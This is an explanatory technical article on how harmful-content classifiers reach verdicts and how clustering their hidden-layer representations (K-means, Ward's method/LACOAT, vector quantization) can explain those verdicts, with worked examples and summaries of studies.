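# Explaining the decisions of harmful-content classifiers by clustering their internal representations

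## How a harmful-content classifier reaches a verdict, and what an explanation should supply

A harmful-content classifier is a model that scores text or images for violations of a content policy, such as threats, hate or sexual content. Social networks, news sites and AI companies receive far more text than people can read, so they use these classifiers. A classifier built on a neural network returns a score without reasons, but researchers have developed several ways to explain it afterwards. The older methods mark the words that raised the score. In other methods, an analyst collects the internal vectors that the network computes for many texts, groups those that lie close together, and tries to name what the texts in a group have in common, for example "threats of violence".

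### From a comment to a verdict

Suppose someone posts "Watch your back on the way home tonight" under a news article. A tokenizer splits the comment into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special classification token in front. The network turns each token into a vector, and a stack of hidden layers revises these vectors, mixing in information from the other tokens at each layer. The vector for "back" therefore differs between a threat and a complaint about back pain. A representation is the vector of activations that a hidden layer produces for one token or for a whole input.

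The verdict comes from one particular vector, the decision representation. In the classifier that Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained to detect toxic comments, it is the last layer's vector for the classification token. A linear layer turns this vector, $h$, into a score, in the simplest form as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $p$ reaches a threshold, the classifier flags the comment. Everything about the comment that affects the score has to pass through $h$. But $h$ has 768 entries in a model of this size and the score is a single number, so very different vectors can lead to the same score. A threat and a slur may both get 0.9.

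The platform decides what happens next. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services, which return several scores for different types of harm. The customer chooses the thresholds and the consequences, such as deletion, an age barrier, a warning label or exclusion from recommendations. Some customers have a human moderator review texts, perhaps only those that score close to the threshold, and others let the software act alone.

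A classifier's verdict depends on the threshold as well as the score. In tests from 2024, Google's Perspective service missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate, and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet its scores ranked the texts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen hateful text outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that threshold settings caused some of the errors they found. Explaining where a score came from does not explain the threshold's effect on the verdict.

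Dhara and Sheth's model is an encoder network that is pre-trained on general text, then fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples of harmful and harmless content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, which also uses a transformer encoder and scores eight categories.

Another design uses a general language model as a judge. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave such models a definition of hate speech and a comment, and asked whether the comment fit the definition. The decision representation here is the vector at the final token of the prompt, from which the model computes the probability of each possible next word, including the two verdict words. On news-site comments that mention race, gender or religion, a fine-tuned encoder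 (BERT) was right in 78 to 88% of cases, depending on the topic, and the small language model Qwen3-4B, without examples in its prompt, was right in 70 to 80%.

The design that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of a larger model as that model runs normally. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear probes at Anthropic to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. A probe uses the same formula as above, but $h$ is now a summary of the larger model's token vectors at some layer. The simplest summary is their average, which works poorly on long prompts because it dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage. One alternative scores every token separately, smooths the scores with a running average and takes the maximum. Another appends a question about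 harmfulness to the prompt and reads only the last token. The better probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier that takes 2% as much compute to run as the larger model. They also make it harder to find a decision representation, because a verdict based on the peak of a running average depends on several token vectors.

### Who wants what explained

A moderator reviewing a flagged comment wants to know which passage triggered the classifier and which rule it might break. The author of a removed comment needs much the same information to contest the removal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and circumstances the service relied on, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground and, where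 applicable, how the service used automated means.

Developers look for patterns of error. An early version of OpenAI's classifier scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and Markov and colleagues responded by adding 69,000 synthetic sentences that paired insults with both demographic groups and harmless objects. Before they could do this, someone had to notice that the model was reacting to the name of a group. Regulators also care about patterns, mostly error rates, and about whether errors affect some groups more than others. The same EU Act requires most online intermediaries to report each year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

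The moderator and the appealing user want to know about one decision, while the developer and the regulator want to know about the model as a whole. Answering one question does not answer the other. A classifier that has learned to recognise threats may still have removed a threatening comment because of a swear word in the same sentence. Explanations of twenty removals do not reveal how the model will treat the next million comments. Clusters of representations primarily describe the model, so using them to explain a single removal requires further argument.

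### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. In moderation, the equivalent would be a reviewer who sees a highlighted insult and upholds a removal, when the score depended on the name of a religion.

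Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show why asking users does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, although all its explanations are false. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human ratings from tests of faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

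The danger of a convincing but unfaithful explanation is greatest with language models used as judges, because they can write out reasons for their own verdicts. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. Tests for the difference are weak. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) accepts the criticism that existing tests of free-form explanations measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

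Highlighted words are easier to test, because an experimenter can remove them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when only those words remain. Both measures have a known flaw, because removing words leaves a comment unlike anything in the model's training data, and a fall in confidence may come from the unusual text.

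Even with imperfect tests, a method that does better on one of these two qualities can do worse on the other. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods on HateXplain, a set of English posts in which annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. Attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, matched the annotators' words best, with an overlap score (F1) of 0.60 against 0.44 for Integrated Gradients. But Integrated Gradients did best when the words each method picked out were removed, lowering the model's confidence by 0.74 against 0.60 for attention. Choosing the method with the most sensible-looking highlights would therefore have meant missing the one that did best on the removal test. Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate classifier with each method, however,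 so the gap reflects differences between models as well as between methods.

### What word-level attribution shows

Word-level attribution gives each token a number for its contribution to the score. Two methods dominate. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a token $i$ in a comment with token set $F$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

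where $v(S)$ is the model's score when it sees only the tokens in $S$. In words: add the token to every possible selection of the other tokens, note how much the score changes, and take a weighted average. The number of selections doubles with each extra token, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the average from a sample. Integrated Gradients instead starts from a blank input $x'$ and moves in small steps to the real input $x$, adding up how strongly the score $F$ responds to each token along the way:

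$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Dhara and Sheth applied both to their classifier. They had fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder from the same family as BERT, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a standard dataset in this field. It contains public comments from about 50 news sites, each with a toxicity score that reflects the share of human raters who found it toxic. Comments that scored 0.5 or more counted as toxic. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, used Civil Comments in a public competition in 2019. It had earlier released a set of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with labels such as "threat" and "insult". Researchers call both sets the Jigsaw dataset.

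On 4,000 test comments, the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.94 and an AUC of about 0.93. These figures overstate how well it works, because only 316 of the comments were toxic. Labeling every comment non-toxic would have given an accuracy of 0.92. The classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments, and 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were not toxic. The imbalance can be far worse in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of the prompts they sampled.

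When the classifier correctly flagged a comment, SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit insults, so a moderator could understand the explanation quickly. In false alarms, it often put the weight on a single swear word or political term in a comment that was not toxic in context, such as a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". Integrated Gradients spread the weight across more words. For a harmless comment that the classifier passed with 99.7% confidence, the top words were "away", "war", "to", "firms" and "suspect", a list with no obvious use. When the classifier missed indirect or rhetorical abuse, the attributions were weak and scattered.

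Dhara and Sheth count the fixation on single words in false alarms as a weakness of SHAP, but it could equally be an accurate picture of a weakness in the classifier. Their study can't be used to tell which, because they chose illustrative cases, read them by eye and didn't test faithfulness. Agreement between SHAP and another method would not have settled the question either. *Ben-Misandry* (2026), a study of a Bengali hate-speech classifier, found that SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, identified the same top words, but it warns that this reflects consistency with its synthetic data rather than real understanding by the model.

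Attribution is still useful. *MUTEX* (2026), a system for Urdu, colours the toxic passages in a comment so that moderators can find them quickly. Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP on the errors of the five commercial services and found that words such as "gay" and "jews" were among the main causes of false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that the weight on such identity words was good for identifying which individual predictions were biased, but unreliable for picking the fairest of several models.

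### Why ask for concepts

A list of word scores hides how the words work together. Take the phrase "your kind", and suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores an empty comment 0.05, either word alone 0.10, and the whole phrase 0.90. The Shapley value of each word is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.10 - 0.05) + (0.90 - 0.10)\bigr] = 0.425$$

Now suppose that each word were offensive and scored 0.475 on its own, while the phrase still scored 0.90. The Shapley values would again be 0.425 each, so the explanation is the same whether the classifier responds to a combination or to two separate insults. Sun surveys methods that recover such interactions by scoring pairs of words or longer passages. These methods still explain one comment at a time, in terms of the words in that comment.

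Moderation policies prohibit kinds of content, such as threats or hatred of a group, and two comments can break the same rule without sharing any vocabulary. "Watch your back on the way home tonight" contains no single word worth highlighting. A developer would want to know whether the classifier treats it like "I will find you and hurt you", and the person who wrote it, on appeal, would want to know whether it was removed as a threat or for some other reason. Both questions concern a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and that many different comments share. If the network detects that property, it must do so in its hidden layers, after combining the words, and the two comments may then have similar representations. An analyst can check this by collecting the hidden-layer vectors for many comments and seeing which ones are close together.

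## From hidden-layer activations to clusters

Before clustering, the analyst has to decide which layer's activations to use, whether each vector should represent a word or a whole comment, and which comments to include. These decisions limit what the clusters can show.

### Which layer

In a fine-tuned classifier, vectors near the input lie close together mainly because the words are similar, while those near the output do so mainly because the comments belong to the same class. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, measured this change in three encoders that they had fine-tuned to detect toxic Wikipedia comments. At every layer, they sorted vectors from 9,000 comments into 600 clusters. They labelled a cluster toxic or non-toxic if more than 90% of its members came from comments of that class, and mixed otherwise. In RoBERTa, 563 of the 600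 clusters were mixed at the input, 521 at layer 6, 145 at layer 7 and 6 at layer 12, the last layer. BERT also has 12 layers but changed later, with 505 mixed clusters at layer 9 and 71 at layer 12.

A class-based cluster is one whose members come almost entirely from one class. The last layer of a fine-tuned encoder has many of these clusters, and it also contains the decision representation, so its clusters are easy to connect to the verdict. But the analyst may learn little from a cluster of toxic comments beyond the verdict. A middle layer may separate threats from slurs more clearly, but the analyst then has to show that the later layers use that separation.

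Without fine-tuning, the classes stay more mixed. Yu and colleagues also prompted Llama 2, a general language model, to judge the comments, and 109 of its 199 clusters were still mixed at the last layer. (The paper's text puts the share of class-based clusters at 83%, but the counts in its table give 45%.)

The best layer also depends on the task. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) use two layers at once and recommend layers 8 and 12 for BERT and RoBERTa. That choice worked well for RoBERTa on film reviews, but on toxic comments, removing the discovered concepts lowered accuracy more with layers 4 and 8 (from 77% to 17%) than with layers 8 and 12 (from 91% to 59%). Someone studying a toxicity classifier should therefore try several layers.

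Another option is to cluster several layers separately and follow each input from its cluster in one layer to its cluster in the next. *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) did this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Four sequences of clusters accounted for 97% of the zeros, and each corresponded to a different way of writing a zero.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, used the same idea to look for a shortcut they had planted. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, after adding a red patch to most cat pictures and a blue patch to most dog pictures. The network learned to rely on the colours, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% on similar pictures to 54% when the patch colours were random. They clustered the activations at four layers. One path contained 4,578 pictures, of which 4,576 had a blue patch. At least 50 of the 52 cats on that path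 had blue patches, so the clusters grouped pictures by patch colour rather than by animal. A moderation classifier that reacts to the name of a religion has learned a similar shortcut, and clustering might expose it in the same way. However, neither study used text, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew which shortcut to look for.

The number of possible paths also grows quickly with the number of clusters per layer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used two or three clusters per layer, which allows 24 paths over four layers. With 100 clusters per layer, there would be 100 million.

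### Words or whole comments

Clustering an encoder's classification-token vectors groups whole comments, while clustering its word vectors groups words in context, which can separate "back" in a threat from "back" in a complaint about pain. Word clusters can therefore help a moderator by showing which part of a comment matters.

The disadvantage is the number of vectors to cluster. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, started with 250,000 sentences from news articles, or about 5 million tokens. To make clustering possible, they dropped words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and function words such as pronouns and prepositions. That left about 210,000 tokens. Where the tokenizer had split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. Yu and colleagues (2024) instead dropped words that occurred fewer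 than five times and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, along with every classification token.

Both filters would cause problems in moderation. Users misspell slurs on purpose to evade detection, and many of these spellings are rare, so requiring at least five occurrences would remove them. Dropping function words would remove "your" from "your kind".

Word vectors from higher layers also contain a lot of information about the rest of the comment. Garg and colleagues found that the vector for "far" in an editor's neutral remark about a Wikipedia edit fell into a group drawn entirely from non-toxic comments, while its vector in a comment insulting a bot fell into one drawn entirely from toxic comments. About a third of the content words in their RoBERTa toxicity data had a different main group in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones. An analyst who sees a cluster as a list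 of words could easily miss this.

When a language model acts as a judge, the vector to cluster is the one at the final token of the prompt. Garg and colleagues instead average all the token vectors, which summarizes the text but does not represent the decision. For probes that score each token separately, individual token vectors are the natural choice.

### Which comments

Clustering all comments can show which harmless ones the classifier treats like harmful ones. Clustering only the flagged comments takes less work, but a cluster of flagged threats may then look consistent because the harmless comments near it are missing.

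Clusters of errors alone are hard to interpret without the rest of the data, though a developer may prefer them because the errors need fixing. If 30% of the errors concern religion, the classifier could be weak on that topic, or 30% of all comments could concern religion. There may also be too few errors to cluster. Yu and colleagues found that clusters tended to be sparse and incoherent with fewer than 1,000 examples, and a good classifier may not make that many errors on its test set.

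### Grouping texts or grouping neurons

The saved activations form a table with one row per comment and one column per neuron. Clustering the rows groups comments that produce similar activations across all neurons, while clustering the columns groups neurons that are active on the same comments. People describe both methods as clustering activations, though they are used to answer different questions.

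Clustering rows produces sets of comments that a person can read, while clustering columns produces sets of neurons, which the analyst has to interpret by looking up the comments that activate them most. One comment can activate several groups of neurons, for example one for violence and one for religion, whereas row clustering puts each comment in a single cluster. The columns can also be learned features. The studies here all cluster rows, although Dalvi and colleagues say they cluster "hidden nodes", which sounds like columns.

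### Readable clusters from another model

The vectors for the comments can come from the classifier or from a separate, general-purpose embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection* (Otey, Biester and Wilson, 2025) compared the two approaches.

They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to separate English hate speech from supportive comments, and it reached an accuracy of 89.3%. For Levantine Arabic they used MARBERT, which its developers had pre-trained on Arabic dialects. It sorted tweets into normal, abusive and hateful ones with an accuracy of 87.9%. Otey and colleagues then clustered only the errors, 196 in English and 106 in Arabic, using four kinds of vector:

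- the classifier's last hidden state for the classification token
- an embedding of the comment from Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings
- an SBERT embedding of a list of linguistic features that a large language model had written about the comment
- the two SBERT embeddings joined together.

In a test of how readable the clusters were, three people looked at each set of five comments, four from one cluster and an intruder from another, and picked the one that did not belong. The answer counted as correct only if the majority found the intruder. A random guess would find it 20% of the time.

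| Vectors | English clusters | Intruder found, English | Intruder found, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's last hidden state | 8 | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| SBERT | 20 | 67.6% | 12.5% |
| Features written by a language model | 16 | 34.3% | 31.6% |
| SBERT and features joined | 21 | 67.6% | 17.6% |

In English, SBERT gave far more readable clusters than the classifier's own vectors, and adding the features did not help. The SBERT clusters mostly followed the group the comments targeted. In one, 92% of the comments concerned gender. The classifier's vectors mostly followed the predicted label. About 97% of the English errors shared their cluster's most common predicted label. Since there were only two labels and every comment was an error, these clusters mainly separated false alarms from missed hate speech. An intruder with the same predicted label would have been hard to spot.

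The number of clusters may partly explain the gap. Otey and colleagues chose this number separately for each kind of vector, and 20 small clusters may be easier to read than 8 larger ones. The Arabic results show that SBERT is not always better. SBERT's Arabic training data was in Modern Standard Arabic, which differs a lot from the Levantine dialect. People did worse than they would have on average by guessing. The samples were probably also small, since 15.8% and 12.5% would match 3 of 19 questions and 2 of 16.

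The main problem with SBERT is that it has no access to the classifier. If a different classifier had made the same 196 mistakes, the SBERT clusters would have been the same. The clusters describe what the errors are about, which helps a developer decide what training data to collect. They can't show that DistilBERT recognises the target group or uses it in its verdict. The features written by a language model have the same problem. For English, the prompt gave the language model the comment, the correct label and the wrong one, and asked what may have led to the mistake. Its answers were guesses made without access to the classifier's activations.

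So the most plausible clusters in this study were not the best candidates for a faithful explanation. A developer could still use SBERT to find a group of errors, then check whether the classifier's own vectors for those comments also lie close together.

### K-means

K-means divides vectors into $K$ clusters so that each vector is as close as possible to the average of its cluster. This average is the centroid. The algorithm tries to minimise the within-cluster sum of squares,

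$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h \in C_k}\lVert h - c_k\rVert^2$$

where $C_k$ is the set of vectors in cluster $k$ and $c_k$ is its centroid. It starts with $K$ provisional centroids and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Then it moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

Suppose a classifier represents each comment with only two numbers instead of 768. The values here are invented.

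| Comment | Vector |
|---|---|
| "Watch your back on the way home tonight" | (5, 1) |
| "I will find you and hurt you" | (6, 1) |
| A news report of a violent attack | (5, 3) |
| A comment with a slur | (1, 5) |
| Another comment with a slur | (1, 6) |
| A complaint that quotes a slur | (2, 5) |

With $K=2$, the best solution puts the two threats and the news report in one cluster, with its centroid at about (5.33, 1.67). The other three comments form the second cluster, with its centroid at about (1.33, 5.33). The squared distances add up to 3.33 in the first cluster and 1.33 in the second, or 4.67 in total. An analyst might name the clusters "violence" and "slurs".

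With $K=3$, the total falls to 1.83. The news report now has its own cluster, and the analyst would probably rename the first cluster "threats". The quoted slur stays with the slurs. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the change from "violence" to "threats" comes only from the analyst's choice of $K$.

The result also depends on the starting centroids. If K-means starts with $K=3$ and uses the news report and the two slurs as centroids, it puts the news report and both threats in one cluster, the first slur and the quoted slur in another, and the second slur on its own. No comment is then closer to a different centroid, so the algorithm stops with a total of 3.83, about twice the best value. Analysts therefore run K-means several times. İrsoy and Alpaydın, for example, ran it from ten random starting points and kept the result with the smallest error.

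The example also shows why a cluster is not a verdict. Suppose the classifier computes its score from these vectors as

$$p = \sigma(7.5 - x - y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two numbers, and flags a comment if $p$ is at least 0.5. The first threat and the first slur both score 0.82, although their vectors are far apart. The second threat scores 0.62 and the news report 0.38, so the classifier flags one and passes the other, yet K-means with $K=2$ puts them in the same cluster. K-means gives every direction equal weight, while the score depends on only one direction, the one given by the classifier's weights. In a real classifier, most of the distance between two comments may lie in directions that have no effect on the score.

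The complaint that quotes a slur scores 0.62, so the classifier flags it by mistake. Its place among the slurs would give a developer a hint about the cause. If the analyst had clustered only flagged comments, the clusters would have included the complaint but not the news report. The threats would have formed their own cluster even with $K=2$.

### Ward's method and LACOAT

Ward's method builds clusters from the bottom up. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose merger adds the least to the within-cluster sum of squares. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with centroids $c_A$ and $c_B$, the increase is

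$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert c_A - c_B\rVert^2$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of vectors in each. The formula follows from the movement of the centroids. After a merger, the new centroid lies between the old ones and closer to that of the larger cluster. Each member is now further from its centroid on average, and adding up the extra squared distances gives this expression.

In the example, joining the two threats raises the total by 0.5, and so does joining the two slurs. Adding the quoted slur to the slurs raises it by 0.83, to 1.83, which matches the best K-means solution with three clusters. Adding the news report to the threats raises it by 2.83, to 4.67. Joining the last two clusters raises it by 44.17. From this jump, the analyst can infer that the data has two widely separated groups.

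The clustering starts with a tie because the first slur is equally close to the second slur and to the quoted one. If the analyst stops at four clusters, the quoted slur is either alone or paired with a real slur, depending on how the software breaks the tie. Ward's method can't undo a merger, so an early choice like this can affect the final clusters in larger datasets.

Unlike K-means, hierarchical clustering merges clusters into a tree, so the analyst can look at the same data at several levels of detail. Dalvi and colleagues used Ward's method to sort BERT's word vectors into 1,000 clusters. They found two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers, one for percentages and one for amounts of money, that merged into a larger cluster of decimals higher in the tree. A tree for a moderation classifier might similarly join threats of violence and threats to publish someone's address.

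Dalvi and colleagues studied BERT as a general language model, so they had no classification decisions to explain. In 2024, Yu and colleagues adapted the approach to classifiers in a method called LACOAT (latent concept attribution). It first uses Ward's method to cluster vectors from the training data, including those of the classification tokens. To explain a new prediction, it uses Integrated Gradients to find the tokens that together account for half of the attribution. It then assigns each of these tokens' vectors to a cluster, and a large language model describes what the cluster's members have in common with the new text. In the last layer of their film-review classifiers, the classification token had the most attribution, so the explanation there was a group of similar reviews.

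Ward's method has no rule for assigning new vectors to clusters, so LACOAT needs an extra step. Yu and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict the cluster from the vector, and tested it on vectors whose cluster they already knew. In the toxicity classifiers, it was almost always right at the input layer. At the last layer, it was right 67% of the time for BERT, 81% for RoBERTa and 64% for XLM-R, a multilingual model related to RoBERTa. The correct cluster was among its top five predictions at least 93% of the time, so many mistakes probably led to a similar cluster. Still, someone appealing a removal could get an explanation from the wrong cluster in up to 36% of cases, even if the clusters were perfect.

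In one of their examples, RoBERTa flagged a harmless comment containing religious and cultural terms as toxic. LACOAT assigned the comment to a cluster with many insults and slurs, and Yu and colleagues suspected that the classifier had learned to associate religion with toxicity. One comment is not enough to establish this, but it gives a developer a specific hypothesis to test, for example by collecting more harmless comments about religion.

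### Vector quantization

Vector quantization replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a limited list called a codebook. Vectors replaced by the same entry form a cluster. K-means can be seen as a simple case, with the centroids as the codebook. Newer methods train the codebook together with a small neural network.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, introduced a method of this kind called VQLC. An encoder first turns the classifier's vector $h$ into a new vector $z$ of the same length. The method then picks the codebook entry closest to $z$,

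$$j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j\rVert^2$$

where $e_j$ is entry $j$. A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that entry alone, and its output is $\hat h$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + 0.25\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_{j^*}]\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing $h$. The second term keeps $z$ close to its codebook entry. The stop-gradient operator, "sg", treats the entry as fixed when computing this term's gradient, so the term moves only the encoder's output. Each entry instead follows a running average of the vectors assigned to it, which is a slower version of the K-means centroid update. If the encoder and decoder left their inputs unchanged, the reconstruction error would equal the sum of squares that K-means minimises.

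The codebook has 400 entries. At the start, the algorithm chooses entries that are far apart, so that they cover unusual vectors as well as common ones. If an entry attracts no vectors for 100 training steps, the algorithm can move it to a vector that the current entries represent badly. After training, VQLC averages the encoded vectors assigned to each entry and uses this centroid to represent the concept.

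The clusters form in the encoder's output, so they can differ from the groups in the classifier's own vectors. This risk is smaller than with SBERT because the encoder takes the classifier's vectors as input and is trained to preserve enough information to rebuild them. But its training does not use the classifier's verdict, so a difference that matters for the verdict may be lost if it contributes little to the vector as a whole.

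VQLC simplifies CLVQ-VAE, a method Garg and colleagues had developed the year before. CLVQ-VAE uses vectors from a lower layer, such as layer 8, to predict those at a higher layer, such as layer 12. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total, so layers share much of the same information. Garg and colleagues wanted a codebook that captures the information the network carries forward and how that information changes between layers. During training, CLVQ-VAE randomly assigns each vector to one of the five nearest codebook entries, with closer entries more likely, which helps spread the vectors over more of the codebook.

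Its decoder is a six-layer transformer that receives both the codebook entries and the encoded vectors from before quantization. The second input makes prediction easier, and Garg and colleagues argue that it lets the codebook capture mainly high-level concepts. But accurate predictions are then weak evidence for the codebook, because the decoder can get the necessary information from the unquantized vectors. VQLC removes this second input and works on a single layer.

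The choice of method can change the explanation of a single comment. Yu and colleagues applied LACOAT, K-means and VQLC to the same toxicity data from the language model Qwen. For one comment that Qwen classified correctly, LACOAT and K-means returned clusters of mainly toxic comments, while most comments in the VQLC cluster were non-toxic. They considered the VQLC cluster the better explanation. A moderator who saw only one of the three clusters would not know that the methods disagreed.

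### What the methods cost

Yu and colleagues compared time and memory on film reviews, using vectors with 2,048 entries from Qwen.

| Method | Memory at 10,000 vectors | Memory in the largest run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 1.9 GB | 2.5 GB at 500,000 vectors | about 9 minutes at 500,000 |
| K-means | 1.8 GB | 17.5 GB at 500,000 vectors | about 7 minutes at 500,000 |
| LACOAT | not given | 229 GB at 200,000 vectors | about 3.5 hours at 100,000 |

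The LACOAT figure is for ordinary computer memory and the others are for graphics processor memory, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference in growth is clear. LACOAT's version of Ward's method compares every pair of vectors. With 200,000 vectors, there are about 20 billion pairs, and storing one 8-byte distance for each takes 160 GB. Doubling the number of vectors quadruples the memory needed, and LACOAT failed in the larger runs. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues had already estimated that 200,000 vectors would need about 400 GB, which is why they discarded so many words.

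K-means compares each vector only with the centroids, so the resources it needs grow in proportion to the amount of data. VQLC processes the data in small batches, and its memory use hardly grows. Mini-batch K-means, a common variant, also works in small batches, but Yu and colleagues did not include it in the comparison. CLVQ-VAE is limited instead by its decoder, which needs resources that grow with the square of the text length, and by having to be trained separately for each pair of layers.

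These limits matter mostly for word vectors. With one vector per comment, 9,000 comments produce about 40 million pairs, which need only about 0.3 GB. Ward's method is practical at that size and also produces a tree. For millions of comments, K-means or VQLC is more realistic. VQLC saves memory but was slightly slower than K-means in this comparison. K-means also did marginally better in ablation tests on the two fine-tuned toxicity encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. For a classifier of that type, there is little reason to choose VQLC unless memory is short.

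## Naming clusters, and why some stay ambiguous

A clustering algorithm lists the members of each cluster but doesn't name it. To name a cluster, an analyst can ask people to read the members, use software to match them to existing labels, or have a language model summarise them. Each method leaves some clusters ambiguous, meaning that people who read the members find several names that fit, or none.

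### People read the members

In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators review 279 word clusters, randomly sampled from the 1,000 in BERT's last layer. The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences the words came from. They decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, named it. They also decided whether it would form a meaningful group with its sibling, the cluster next to it in the tree.

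After disagreements were resolved, 243 clusters (87.1%) counted as meaningful and 36 (12.9%) did not. Of the 187 sibling pairs that the annotators judged, 142 (75.9%) made sense as one larger group. Of the 174 different labels, 152 described meanings, such as assault, weather or German place names, and the other 22 described spelling, word form or position in the sentence.

Fleiss' kappa for the question of whether a cluster was meaningful was 0.61. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

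$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The answers matched 91.7% of the time. But most clusters were meaningful, so people who answered "yes" at the same rate without looking would have matched about 79% of the time. A kappa of 0.61 means that the annotators closed about three fifths of the gap between 79% and 100%.

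Agreement between independent readers was probably lower, because the calculation compares each annotator with a final answer that the annotator helped produce. The agreement figure also covers only whether a cluster had a meaning, so two annotators could both have answered "yes" with different names in mind. And the 87.1% can't be used to estimate how many clusters in a toxicity classifier would make sense, because it comes from BERT as a general language model, run on news articles.

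Some ambiguity comes from the clustering method. Garg and colleagues showed annotators word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews. Agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for clusters from the hierarchical method and 0.864 for groups from their codebook method, CLVQ-VAE. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study used only 19 sentences.

### Software matches existing labels

Hand annotation is slow, so Dalvi and colleagues used it for only one layer and wrote software to compare clusters with labels that linguists had already defined. A cluster $C$ gets a label if at least 90% of its members carry it:

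$$\frac{|C \cap L|}{|C|} \ge 0.9$$

where $L$ is the set of all items with that label. They tried ten labelling schemes on all 1,000 clusters of the last layer. Parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did best, but matched only 297 clusters (30%). Capitalisation came next with 229, and a set of semantic tags matched 96. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the matches rose to 50%.

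The annotators found a meaning in 87% of the clusters they sampled, so many clusters must have had a meaning people could recognize even though they matched no part of speech. When a cluster does match, the label can still hide a distinction. For example, BERT put percentages and amounts of money in separate clusters, but the software labelled both "cardinal number".

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the 90% rule to seven models. The share of clusters that matched at least one label ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R. XLM-R's tokenizer cuts words into many small pieces, and many of its clusters contained words with the same string of letters, so its higher share does not mean that its clusters are more useful.

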